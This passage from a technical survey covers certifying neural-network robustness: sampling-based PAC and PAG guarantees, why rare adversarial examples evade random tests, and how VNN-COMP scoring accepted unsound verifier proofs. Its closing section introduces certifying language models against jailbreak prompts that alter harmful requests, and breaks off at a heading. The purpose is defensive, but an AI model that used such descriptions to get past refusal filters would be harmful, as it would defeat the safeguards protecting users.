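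Liu and colleagues enclose a detector's outputs in a box. They set its proportions with 30,000 random perturbations and its overall size with 5,000 more. Only the size, a single number, needs a guarantee, so the required number of runs doesn't grow with the number of outputs. A solver then checks whether the detector would still report the object for every output in the box, including the step in which the detector deletes overlapping detections. If the solver finds an output that would make the detector miss the object, the method uses further runs to estimate how far that output is from any the network produces, then removes a sphere around it from the box.

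With 37,000 runs in total, the method gave ε = δ = 0.02 for pixel changes of up to one or two brightness levels. Between 98.6% and 100% of the certified detections passed a check with a million random perturbations. The method was four to ten times faster than a plain scenario test with a million runs, which gave a weaker guarantee.

| Work | Network | ε | δ | Network runs per input | Time per input |
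|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PROVEN* | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.001 | none | none | 67 seconds |
| Anderson and Sojoudi | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 25,026 for each radius | 9 minutes |
| Webb and colleagues | DenseNet, 2 million parameters | estimate only | none | sets of 300, moved repeatedly | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, rotation | vision transformer, 86 million parameters | 0.05 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7,260 | 50 seconds |
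| Hashemi and colleagues, hull | BiSeNet, 12.5 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.003 | 12,000 | 18 minutes |
| Hashemi and colleagues, box only | HRNetV2, 65.9 million parameters | 0.01 | 0.003 | 921 for calibration | 3.5 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | YOLOv8x, 68 million parameters | 0.02 | 0.02 | 37,000 | not comparable |

### Rare is not absent

A network can pass a test at ε = 0.0001 and still have an adversarial example that a simple attack finds. This is expected when inputs have many dimensions.

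Suppose a flat boundary cuts through the ℓ2 ball around a photograph at 1.25% of the radius from the centre, and every image beyond it gets a different answer. If the ball were a disc, the part beyond the boundary would cover 49% of it. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and in that many dimensions the same part holds 0.00006% of the volume. A random point's distance from the centre is spread across all these dimensions, so along any one direction it typically lies only 0.26% of the radius from the centre, which puts the boundary almost five standard deviations away.

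The zero-failure test for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001 takes 69,075 runs, and this network passes it 96% of the time. Random sampling would need 1.6 million images on average to find one failure. An attacker moving straight toward the boundary reaches it after an eightieth of the certified radius, and can find the direction from the gradient of the margin, which takes one backward pass to compute. A smaller ε would not help much. If the boundary were at 5% of the radius, the failure probability would be below 10⁻⁸⁰, which no practical sample could distinguish from zero.

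The same result holds when the perturbation of each pixel is limited. Suppose that the margin is a weighted sum with weights of equal size, and that independent noise of up to 8 brightness levels on every value changes the answer once in 10,000 times. An attacker can then change the answer by shifting 4.4% of the values by one level each.

Certificates for real networks can also hold when the ball contains adversarial examples. Anderson and Sojoudi's average radius of 0.569 shows this without an attack. On the usual scale, where black is 0 and white is 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image. The network gives the grey image one answer, so that image is an adversarial example for every digit that gets a different one. Yet it lies inside a ball in which the rival class wins at most 0.1% of random draws. The paper lists CROWN's radius of 0.0096 as the smallest adversarial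 distortion, but that is only a lower bound. For most digits, the nearest adversarial example is between 0.0096 and 0.5 away.

In *PRoA*, Zhang and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 images at random to between 70% and 130% of their original size, and certified 63.3% of them at a tolerance of 5%. When they tried a grid of sizes instead, the network was correct at every size for only 45.4%. Some certified images may be ones that the network labels wrongly at every size. But it labelled 93.9% of images correctly after random changes in colour saturation, so such images can explain only about 6 points of the 18-point gap. More than a tenth of the images were therefore certified even though a search over size alone could find a failure.

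Even in a network with only six inputs, ten billion random samples missed violations in the collision-detection test. Webb and colleagues concede that when an effective adversary is present, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### Noise and wear

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that the inputs a network receives in use come from non-adversarial distributions, and that worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement for practical networks and the tools that verify them. Liu and colleagues add that requiring it often lowers a network's accuracy considerably. Zhang and colleagues compare a neural network that occasionally fails to a wireless network, which engineers accept although it sometimes loses a message.

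The failure probability can also be more informative than a worst-case verdict. Suppose two networks for a self-driving car both have an adversarial example close to some photograph, but sensor noise changes one network's answer once in a hundred frames and the other's once in a billion. A worst-case verifier rejects both. Webb and colleagues make this point about vehicles, whose manufacturers have to decide whether an imperfect network is safe enough to use.

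The certificate's value depends on how well the sampled distribution matches the perturbations the network will meet in use. Noise added independently to each pixel is mild compared with dirt, blur and poor light, which change many pixels together. For the same ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues certified 86% of photographs against changes in colour saturation but only 17% against blur. The tolerance ε also has to reflect how often the network is used. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so ε = 0.0001 allows about 11 changed answers in that time.

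Wear is a further problem because it affects every frame the same way. If a camera's mount slips by 12°, every later frame is tilted by 12°. A certificate that tolerates failure on 5% of rotations up to 35° either way allows a 3.5° band of failing angles, and a camera stuck in that band will get the same scene wrong every time. If the tilts in a large fleet are spread evenly over the full range, the certificate limits the share of affected cameras to 5%. The owner of a single camera would learn more by measuring its tilt and testing the network at that angle.

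## Extending a certificate from single inputs to the whole input distribution

A certificate for one input does not cover the next one the network receives. A system could certify every input as it arrives, but *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) describes this as too slow for most practical systems, even with approximate verifiers. Instead, one can check a random sample in advance and infer how often other inputs from the same source would pass.

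Certified accuracy on a random sample of inputs also gives a lower bound for the distribution they came from. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5. If those photographs are a random sample, the Clopper-Pearson bound shows with 99% confidence that at least 67% of photographs from the same distribution would be certified at that radius. But this doesn't help a user decide whether a particular new photograph is robust.

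### PAC verification of global robustness

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* starts from the robustness risk, the probability that a random input has at least one failure within radius r. A PAC verifier has to estimate this risk to within a chosen margin, with confidence 1 − δ. If a failure means a wrong answer rather than a changed one, the network's mistakes on unperturbed inputs count too, so the risk cannot fall below the ordinary error rate. The verifier therefore compares the risk with that rate instead of zero.

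The definition needs a distribution of inputs. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values would look like static, so the paper uses a probabilistic program that generates handwritten characters through a series of random choices. The program can produce as many characters as the tester wants, and a good one avoids ambiguous characters, for which a changed answer might be correct. The guarantee covers the generated characters, and it applies to real characters only as far as they resemble the generated ones.

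Nearly all networks have some adversarial examples, so the paper also allows a share t of each character's perturbations to fail. Random draws cannot directly check a share as small as 10⁻¹⁰. However, random changes to many pixels shift the margin by an amount that roughly follows a normal curve, so the program measures the margin on 200 random perturbations of each character and uses the curve to estimate how often the margin changes sign. It also runs multilevel splitting on 60 characters, fits a regression line to the results, and uses the line to correct the estimates for all the others.

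The paper tests this on one handwritten-character classifier. Using 800 characters and just under two hours of computing, it estimates that 95% of characters have a failure share of at most 10⁻⁵, 86% at most 10⁻¹⁰, and 74% at most 10⁻¹⁵.

These are good estimates, but they are not a PAC certificate, because the verdict on each character comes from a regression with no bound δ on its probability of error. If every verdict were correct, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 5.8 percentage points at 99% confidence for 800 characters. The paper treats its estimates as unbiased and judges their accuracy by their variation between repetitions, but a regression can be wrong in the same direction every time. At 10⁻¹⁵, splitting alone gives 76.4% on average and the regression method gives 73.5%, a gap of about three standard errors.

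Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that guarantees with one tolerance inside another are hard to interpret and compare. They propose a single number, tower robustness, which is the probability that the network answers correctly on a random perturbation of a random input. To bound it, they run a binomial test on each input and combine the results. This seems more complicated than necessary, because a tester could draw a new input and one perturbation of it for every trial and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound directly. Tower robustness is also the same for a network that fails on every perturbation of 1% of inputs and one that fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, although the difference matters to users.

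### Robust where the network is confident

Another approach is to require robustness only where the network is confident. Prediction confidence is the largest class score after softmax has turned the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It is unrelated to the statistical confidence 1 − δ. Inputs near a boundary between classes usually have low prediction confidence, so this requirement excludes most of the failures that no useful classifier can avoid.

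Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, proved this property exactly for small networks. Their verifier analyses two copies of the network, one for each input, and looks for two nearby inputs that get different answers, at least one of them confident. For a network that rates credit applicants, it found such pairs at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved there were none above 0.75. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes bounds on the lowest threshold at which such a proof holds.

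Reasoning about two inputs at once takes a lot of computation. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the earlier method could handle only 15 ReLU neurons, while theirs handles 500. They also relax the property so that a pair of inputs counts as a failure only if the network is confident in both answers. Another definition of global robustness limits how far the outputs may differ between any two nearby inputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that verifiers for this definition could already handle several thousand neurons. The definition suits controllers, but a small change in the scores can still change a classifier's answer.

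### Two numbers for every input

Blohm and colleagues replace the exact proof with a sample. They call the result "probably approximately global" (PAG) robustness.

The tester uses a robustness oracle, which takes one input and returns how far that input can move before the network's answer changes. One oracle is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps and returns the distance at which the answer first changes. Another is auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes linear bounds. It can only confirm or fail to confirm a given radius, so the tester searches for the largest radius it confirms.

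Each input is then a point in a plane, with its robustness and its prediction confidence as coordinates. Suppose a tester wants to claim that every prediction with confidence at least κ is robust to radius r. The counterexamples are the points with confidence at least κ and robustness below r, which lie in one corner of the plane. Each choice of r and κ gives a different corner.

### Covering every corner with an ε-net

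The zero-failure test is enough for one claim fixed in advance. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, it needs 46,050 images, none of which may fall in the corner. But a user usually wants to choose r and κ after looking at the data, which would invalidate the test.

Given a family of regions, an ε-net is a finite set of points that contains at least one point from every region whose probability is at least ε. If the sampled images form an ε-net for the corners, any corner without a sampled point has probability below ε. The tester can therefore pick the corner after seeing the data.

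There are infinitely many corners, but they can divide a finite set of points in only a limited number of ways. The proof that a random sample is probably an ε-net uses this:

1. Suppose that the s sampled images miss some corner of probability ε or more. Imagine drawing a second batch of s images. It would almost certainly contain at least εs/2 images from that corner.
2. Shuffle the two batches together and split them again at random. The chance that all of those εs/2 images land in the second batch is at most 2^(−εs/2).
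3. Corners can divide the 2s points in at most (2s)² ways, so the total chance of missing any of them is at most about (2s)² · 2^(−εs/2).

The exponent 2 in (2s)² is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the corners, the largest number of points from which they can pick out every subset. They can do this for two points but never for three, because a corner that contains both the most robust and the least confident of three points must contain all three.

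Setting this chance to δ/2 = 0.005 with ε = 0.0001 gives s = 989,534. At that size, (2s)² is about 3.9 trillion and 2^(−εs/2) is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and their product is 0.005. The number of images needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or network weights, because the oracle reduces every input to two numbers.

### The PAG theorem

A probability below ε can still be a useless guarantee. If only one image in 10,000 reaches the threshold κ, all of those images could fail without the corner's probability exceeding 0.0001. The theorem therefore also uses the sample to show that at least a share p_min of images reach κ, which uses up the other half of δ:

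> With confidence 1 − δ, the following holds for every radius r and every prediction-confidence threshold κ that enough sampled images reach. If every sampled image with prediction confidence of at least κ has robustness of at least r, then among new images with prediction confidence of at least κ, the fraction with robustness below r is less than ε/p_min.

In the published setting, ε = 0.0001 and δ = p_min = 0.01, so the guarantee is that fewer than 1% of confident predictions fail. A threshold qualifies only if at least about 1.3% of the sampled images exceed it, where the extra 0.3% allows for sampling error. The guarantee is stronger at lower thresholds because more images reach them. If at least 40% of images reach κ, the same ε guarantees a failure rate below 0.025%.

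For each confidence threshold κ, the radius is the lowest robustness among the sampled images with confidence of at least κ. Suppose five images have confidences of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99 and robustness of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05, respectively. A threshold of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.05, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 0.02. The radius rises in steps as confidence increases. Since it depends only on confidence, a new image's radius can be found with a single run of the network, without the oracle.

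This radius has a weaker guarantee than the theorem's guarantee for a fixed threshold, because the threshold depends on the image. The probability that a random image is less robust than its radius indicates is below ε times the number of steps. The experiments produced between 3 and 60 steps, so with ε = 0.0001 this bound is at most 0.6%.

A single vulnerable image that the network classifies confidently lowers the radius at every threshold up to that image's confidence. A claim about a given r and κ has a 50% chance of holding on all 989,534 sampled images only if its true failure probability is about 7 in 10 million, less than a hundredth of the certified ε.

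### Forty networks

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks that classified either CIFAR-10 photographs or MNIST handwritten digits. Half had standard training and half adversarial training. They used the setting above when the attack was the oracle. For the verifier, which takes longer per image, they relaxed the setting to ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which needs 31,635 images and limits failures among confident predictions to 5%.

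They then ran the same oracle on 10,000 test images that they had not used for training or certification. The table shows how many runs had test results consistent with the guarantee, and the average time per run on a desktop computer.

| Network | Parameters | Images | Oracle | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer | 39,000 | MNIST | attack | 25 of 25, 0.2 min | 19 of 25, 0.3 min |
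| Three-layer | 39,000 | MNIST | verifier | 25 of 25, 8.3 min | 25 of 25, 8.3 min |
| ConvBig | 1.7 million | MNIST | verifier | 15 of 15, 245 min | 13 of 15, 246 min |
| ResNet20 | 272,000 | CIFAR-10 | attack | 17 of 25, 4.5 min | 25 of 25, 133 min |
| VGG11 | 9.5 million | CIFAR-10 | attack | 25 of 25, 39 min | 22 of 25, 308 min |

In total, 211 of 230 runs agreed. Five of the six disagreements for the three-layer network came from the same split of the data, and the paper reports a similar pattern for ResNet20. Blohm and colleagues suspect that the sampled images in those splits differed from the test images. Excluding these two groups of 25 runs, 5 of 180 runs disagreed, or 2.8%, compared with a δ of 1%.

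Two of those five, the ConvBig runs, seem to disagree only because of an error in the paper's check. The check allows 10 test images per step to fall below their own radius, but the paper's formula gives 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. The worst ConvBig run had 44 such images over at least three steps, so it is within the correct limit of at least 75. With this correction, every run that used the verifier agrees.

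Some of the other disagreements may be due to chance. At the highest thresholds, only a little over a hundred test images count. The worst failure rate in any run was 1.7%, which two failures among 118 images would give.

### When the oracle is an attack

The theorem holds for any oracle, but it bounds only how often the oracle's distance estimate falls below r. A sound verifier never overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so if it returns less than r for fewer than 1% of confident predictions, the true distance is also below r for fewer than 1%. An attack can only overestimate the distance, as *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes, so the true failure rate can exceed the certified one by an unknown amount, and using more images does not reduce this error.

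The test images cannot reveal this error either, since the same attack measured them. The 211 agreements show that an oracle's results carry over from one set of images to another, but not that the attack found the nearest adversarial examples.

The problem is worse for adversarially trained networks. Mu and Lim point out that ranking models by their resistance to an attack may not match their true ranking, especially if the attack was also used in training. Fifteen of the 40 networks here were trained on adversarial images and then tested with a gradient attack as the oracle. This was the only oracle used for the largest network, VGG11, so its certificate means only that this attack would rarely succeed within the stated radius.

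### Noisy copies of the same photographs

The theorem also requires independent images from the distribution on which the network will be used. Blohm and colleagues needed 989,534 images but had set aside only a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. They sampled these at random and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every pixel value, so each photograph was used about 99 times on average.

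The draws are independent, but they come from a distribution of noisy versions of 10,000 photographs, and adding noise does not produce the kinds of photograph missing from those 10,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues also add noise to their calibration inputs, but their deployed system adds the same kind of noise to every new input. The calibration inputs and the new input therefore remain exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, and exchangeability is all that the guarantee requires.

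The reply from Blohm and colleagues is a theorem about distribution shift. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The guarantee for confident predictions then weakens from ε/p_min to

> (ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

because the corner may be more probable than the sample suggests, and the confident predictions rarer. In the published setting, Λ = 0.0001 doubles the limit from 1% to 2%, Λ = 0.001 raises it to 12%, and from Λ = 0.005 on it gives no guarantee at all. Lower confidence thresholds can tolerate more. If p_min is 0.4, Λ = 0.005 still gives 1.3%.

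The theorem is correct, but it probably cannot fix these certificates. The background of an MNIST digit is almost entirely pure black until noise is added, so a simple program could tell the noisy digits from the originals nearly every time. Λ is therefore close to 1 for the images themselves. The proof needs only the distance between the two distributions of points in the plane, which may be much smaller. But by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of even one corner to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 106,000 original images.

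The tester could instead use each of the 10,000 photographs once, without noise. The ε-net formula then gives ε = 0.72%. The resulting limit is 1.8% for thresholds that 40% of images reach, but it is 72%, which is useless, for the most confident 1% of predictions. This guarantee is weaker than the published one, but it needs no assumption about noise.

### The oracle carries the cost

The number of oracle calls does not depend on the network, but the time per call does. The verifier took 0.016 seconds per image for the three-layer network and 0.46 seconds for ConvBig. At the stricter setting with 989,534 images, ConvBig would need more than five days instead of four hours. Blohm and colleagues also tried Marabou, a complete verifier, but it was too slow for repeated experiments. Attacks also take longer on more robust networks because they need more steps to change the answer. The runs on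 VGG11 took eight times as long after adversarial training. For large language models, even one call to a sound oracle takes too much computation.

The ε-net covers every possible threshold, but a user who needs only 100 thresholds, chosen in advance, can save time by making fewer calls. The zero-failure argument covers all radii at once for each threshold, and dividing δ/2 among the 100 thresholds reduces the number of images needed to about 99,000, a tenth of the published number. ConvBig would then take about 13 hours at ε = 0.0001.

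Another way is to verify similar inputs in groups, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes. The paper points out that most verifiers check inputs one at a time, even when many of them are similar. A sample made of 99 noisy copies of each photograph would suit this method well, but a sample of distinct photographs, which gives the better guarantee, would benefit less.

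## The benchmarks and the size of the networks tested

Researchers usually test certification methods on their own choice of networks, images and radii, which makes results hard to compare. For deterministic verifiers, the best common test is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark is regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 tasks in total. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

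### How the organisers score an answer

Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave the task undecided. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided task earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 18 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080.

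Nobody knows the right answer to most tasks in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see whether it violates the property. If no tool finds a counterexample, they accept the proof. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only when a competitor can refute it. A tool that guessed "robust" would gain points on average if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses went unrefuted.

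### What the winner solved

The table lists ten benchmarks with α,β-CROWN's results. The effective input dimension is the number of input values that can change. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, and the last column separates them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proved / refuted / undecided in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
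| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench, artificial networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 20 / 12 / 0 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 95.2% | 8 / 12 / 1 |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 123 / 0 / 77 |
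| CORA, small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 25 / 127 / 28 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 100% | 18 / 0 / 0 |

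Across the regular track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. More than a third of these solutions were counterexamples, so a high share of solved tasks can mean that the networks are fragile. On the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved anything in either year. Results also change from year to year partly because the tasks differ, as the organisers ask for benchmarks that generate tasks from a random seed.

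Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each and advise pilots on how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the original proof attempts took days, and others never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN completes many proofs in about two seconds.

### The language benchmark

safeNLP is the closest the competition comes to language models. It uses two small classifiers for chatbot safety, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. Its designers built each task in four steps:

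1. Take a sentence and make many variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Convert every variant into an embedding of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as points in space.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Require the classifier to give the same, correct answer everywhere in the box.

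The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the verifier has 20 seconds per box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 boxes. It found a misclassified point in 61% of them, even though the designers had trained the classifiers on adversarial points from such boxes. A proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger network that computes the embeddings. A point in the box also need not correspond to any sentence.

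### Why the parameter count misleads

The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values of a photograph. If only one value can change, the perturbation set is a line segment, which a verifier can cut into short pieces and check one by one. This is much easier than one would expect for a network with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN also proved the tasks in which every value can change, but a small enough radius can make even these easy, and the benchmark's description doesn't give the radius. The smoothing results on ImageNet do include one.

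The networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide each input's range into 1,000 parts and check a million small squares. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the same division gives 10^15 boxes. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR photograph, halving each range gives more than 10^924 boxes. Many of the 67 million parameters are zeros, because the designers stacked separate computations into one fully connected network. Five tools solved all 32 tasks in 2026, including SobolBox, which only samples the network.

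A tiny network can be harder to verify than a large one. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and the competition lists its network at 275 parameters and six inputs. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN solved any of its 80 tasks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all, and no other tool proved any. The tasks cover large rings of possible drone states instead of a small ball around one input, which lets many neurons switch between active and inactive.

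The type of layer also matters. The vision transformers have less than a thirtieth of the parameters of the CIFAR-100 networks and the same number of inputs, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks undecided, compared with 40 for CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks select their images differently.

### Choices that shape the scores

The vision transformers are much simpler than those in practical use. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a token's values by their own spread, which changes with the input, so a verifier would have to bound a quotient of two uncertain numbers. Batch normalisation uses constants fixed during training, so it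 is a linear step at test time.

The perturbation radii are also small. Each pixel value in the transformer tasks can change by 1/255, a single brightness step. MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of the MetaRoom tasks.

Designers also filter the images. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, since those would not distinguish good tools from simple ones. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, solved 46% of all regular tasks in 2026. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but produced no proofs because of the filter. On MalBeWare, a malware benchmark without such a filter, it solved 149 of 150 tasks. Ladner and colleagues suggest that benchmarks this easy are of little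 use for measuring further progress.

The 2026 benchmark Challenging Certified Training shows how much the choice of test images can affect a verifier's score. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be verifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out. The designer then chose ten images per network for the benchmark, six of which had timed out or taken more than 100 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these 60 tasks.

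The results on all 10,000 images are therefore more informative for a user than the competition score:

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Correct without attack | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
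| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At radius 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the higher ordinary accuracy but the lower certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images, so the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, and it is unclear from these runs which network is more robust.

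Time limits are short because they should total no more than six hours per benchmark. The transformers and CIFAR-100 networks get 100 seconds per image. A user with one safety-critical network could wait much longer, so the share of problems solved understates what the tools can do on a single problem.

### Statistical answers in a contest for proofs

The organisers accept only three verdicts (the property holds, it does not hold, or the result is unknown), so a tool cannot report a failure rate ε or an error probability δ. In 2025, two tools nevertheless based some of their "holds" verdicts on samples.

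SobolBox evaluates the network at evenly spread points, searches near the most promising points for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of the outputs violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV mostly uses deterministic methods, but for larger networks it can use conformal prediction, which gives only an average-case guarantee.

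The scores for these verdicts depend on how the organisers checked counterexamples. Rounding differs between computers, so an input can violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of scores for 2025. The official ranking accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no margin for error when the organisers reran it. The alternative allowed an error of one millionth.

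On safeNLP, SobolBox found 215 counterexamples and claimed a proof for nearly all the remaining boxes. The official count accepted 795 of these proofs. α,β-CROWN, the winner, decided every task and found that the property held in only 433, so at least 362 of the accepted proofs contradict its results. With the tolerance, 382 of the 795 were scored as wrong answers, and SobolBox's safeNLP score fell from 6,950 points to −54,170.

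NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks and found no counterexamples. The official ranking accepted all 190 and placed NNV first, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which had 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance applied, 19 of the proofs were wrong and NNV's total was −1,140. Kaulen and colleagues do not say where NNV used conformal prediction, but this pattern strongly suggests it did so here. If so, the 19 proofs may have been correct as average-case certificates and wrong only as answers to the competition's worst-case question.

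The same tool got the top score on a benchmark for the object detector YOLO, with 71 proofs out of 72. No tool found a counterexample there, so a verdict based on sampling received the same score as a real proof.

Both tools behaved differently in 2026. SobolBox reported no proofs on safeNLP. Of its 204 accepted proofs, 203 were for tasks with two to five inputs, where a sample can cover the box fairly densely. It still gave two wrong answers on these tasks, both on the five-input cGAN benchmark. NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, fewer than the winner's 127, and gave no wrong answers on any benchmark.

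### Benchmarks built to catch false proofs

A false proof on the vision transformer benchmark would probably go unnoticed, because the designers removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, leaving competitors almost no chance of finding a counterexample. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues do not explain ACT's transformer result, and it should not count as progress on transformers until someone has checked the proofs. It still lowered the score of the competition winner, α,β-CROWN, on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

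Two other benchmarks contain tasks whose answers the designers know. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT problems into networks, using the same kind of translation used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable but may take any value from 0 to 1. The network has two outputs, one of which is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, which is true for half of the tasks.

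These networks are the extreme case of a rare failure because all their counterexamples are corners of the input box, which together have zero volume. A random point from the box has zero probability of being a counterexample, so an average-case certificate would be true for all 100 networks, however small its ε. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on these networks in 2025. Three tools solved every task that year, and four did in 2026.

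SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks cannot find. In 2025 all 50 of its tasks had one, so any claimed proof was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA (the verifier, not the image benchmark of the same name) found none and claimed 18 proofs. The official ranking still awarded points for these 30 false proofs, because no counterexample passed the exact check. When the check allowed the tolerance, NeuralSAT's total fell from 420 points to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

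The organisers changed how they check counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the task's limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof. This protects correct proofs from rounding errors, but false proofs can be accepted if all the known counterexamples are borderline.

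SoundnessBench also gained tasks without a planted counterexample, so a tool can no longer assume every property is false. Vibecheck solved 53 of the 60 tasks without a mistake. α,β-CROWN solved 59 but lost first place on the benchmark because of one wrong answer. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came second overall, with no wrong answers on any benchmark.

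The organisers penalise both false proofs and counterexamples that fail their check. A late bug in a new tool, Agate, corrupted its counterexamples, and the tool finished last with 955 penalties. A false proof that nobody refutes can't be detected from the scores. Ladner and colleagues therefore propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that can be checked independently.

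## Certifying language models against altered prompts

VNN-COMP's language benchmark tests classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. For models with billions of parameters, researchers certify the answers without analyzing the weights. Most of their methods adapt randomized smoothing by deleting, masking or replacing words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

The perturbation set may allow an attacker to replace at most d words or tokens, append a suffix of at most d tokens, or insert tokens elsewhere. Most recent work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. The unaltered input is then a harmful request, and the certificate should guarantee that the system still refuses after the attacker alters it. The system may be the deployed model, a vote over many runs of it, or a separate filter that checks the prompt first.

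### The deletion certificate

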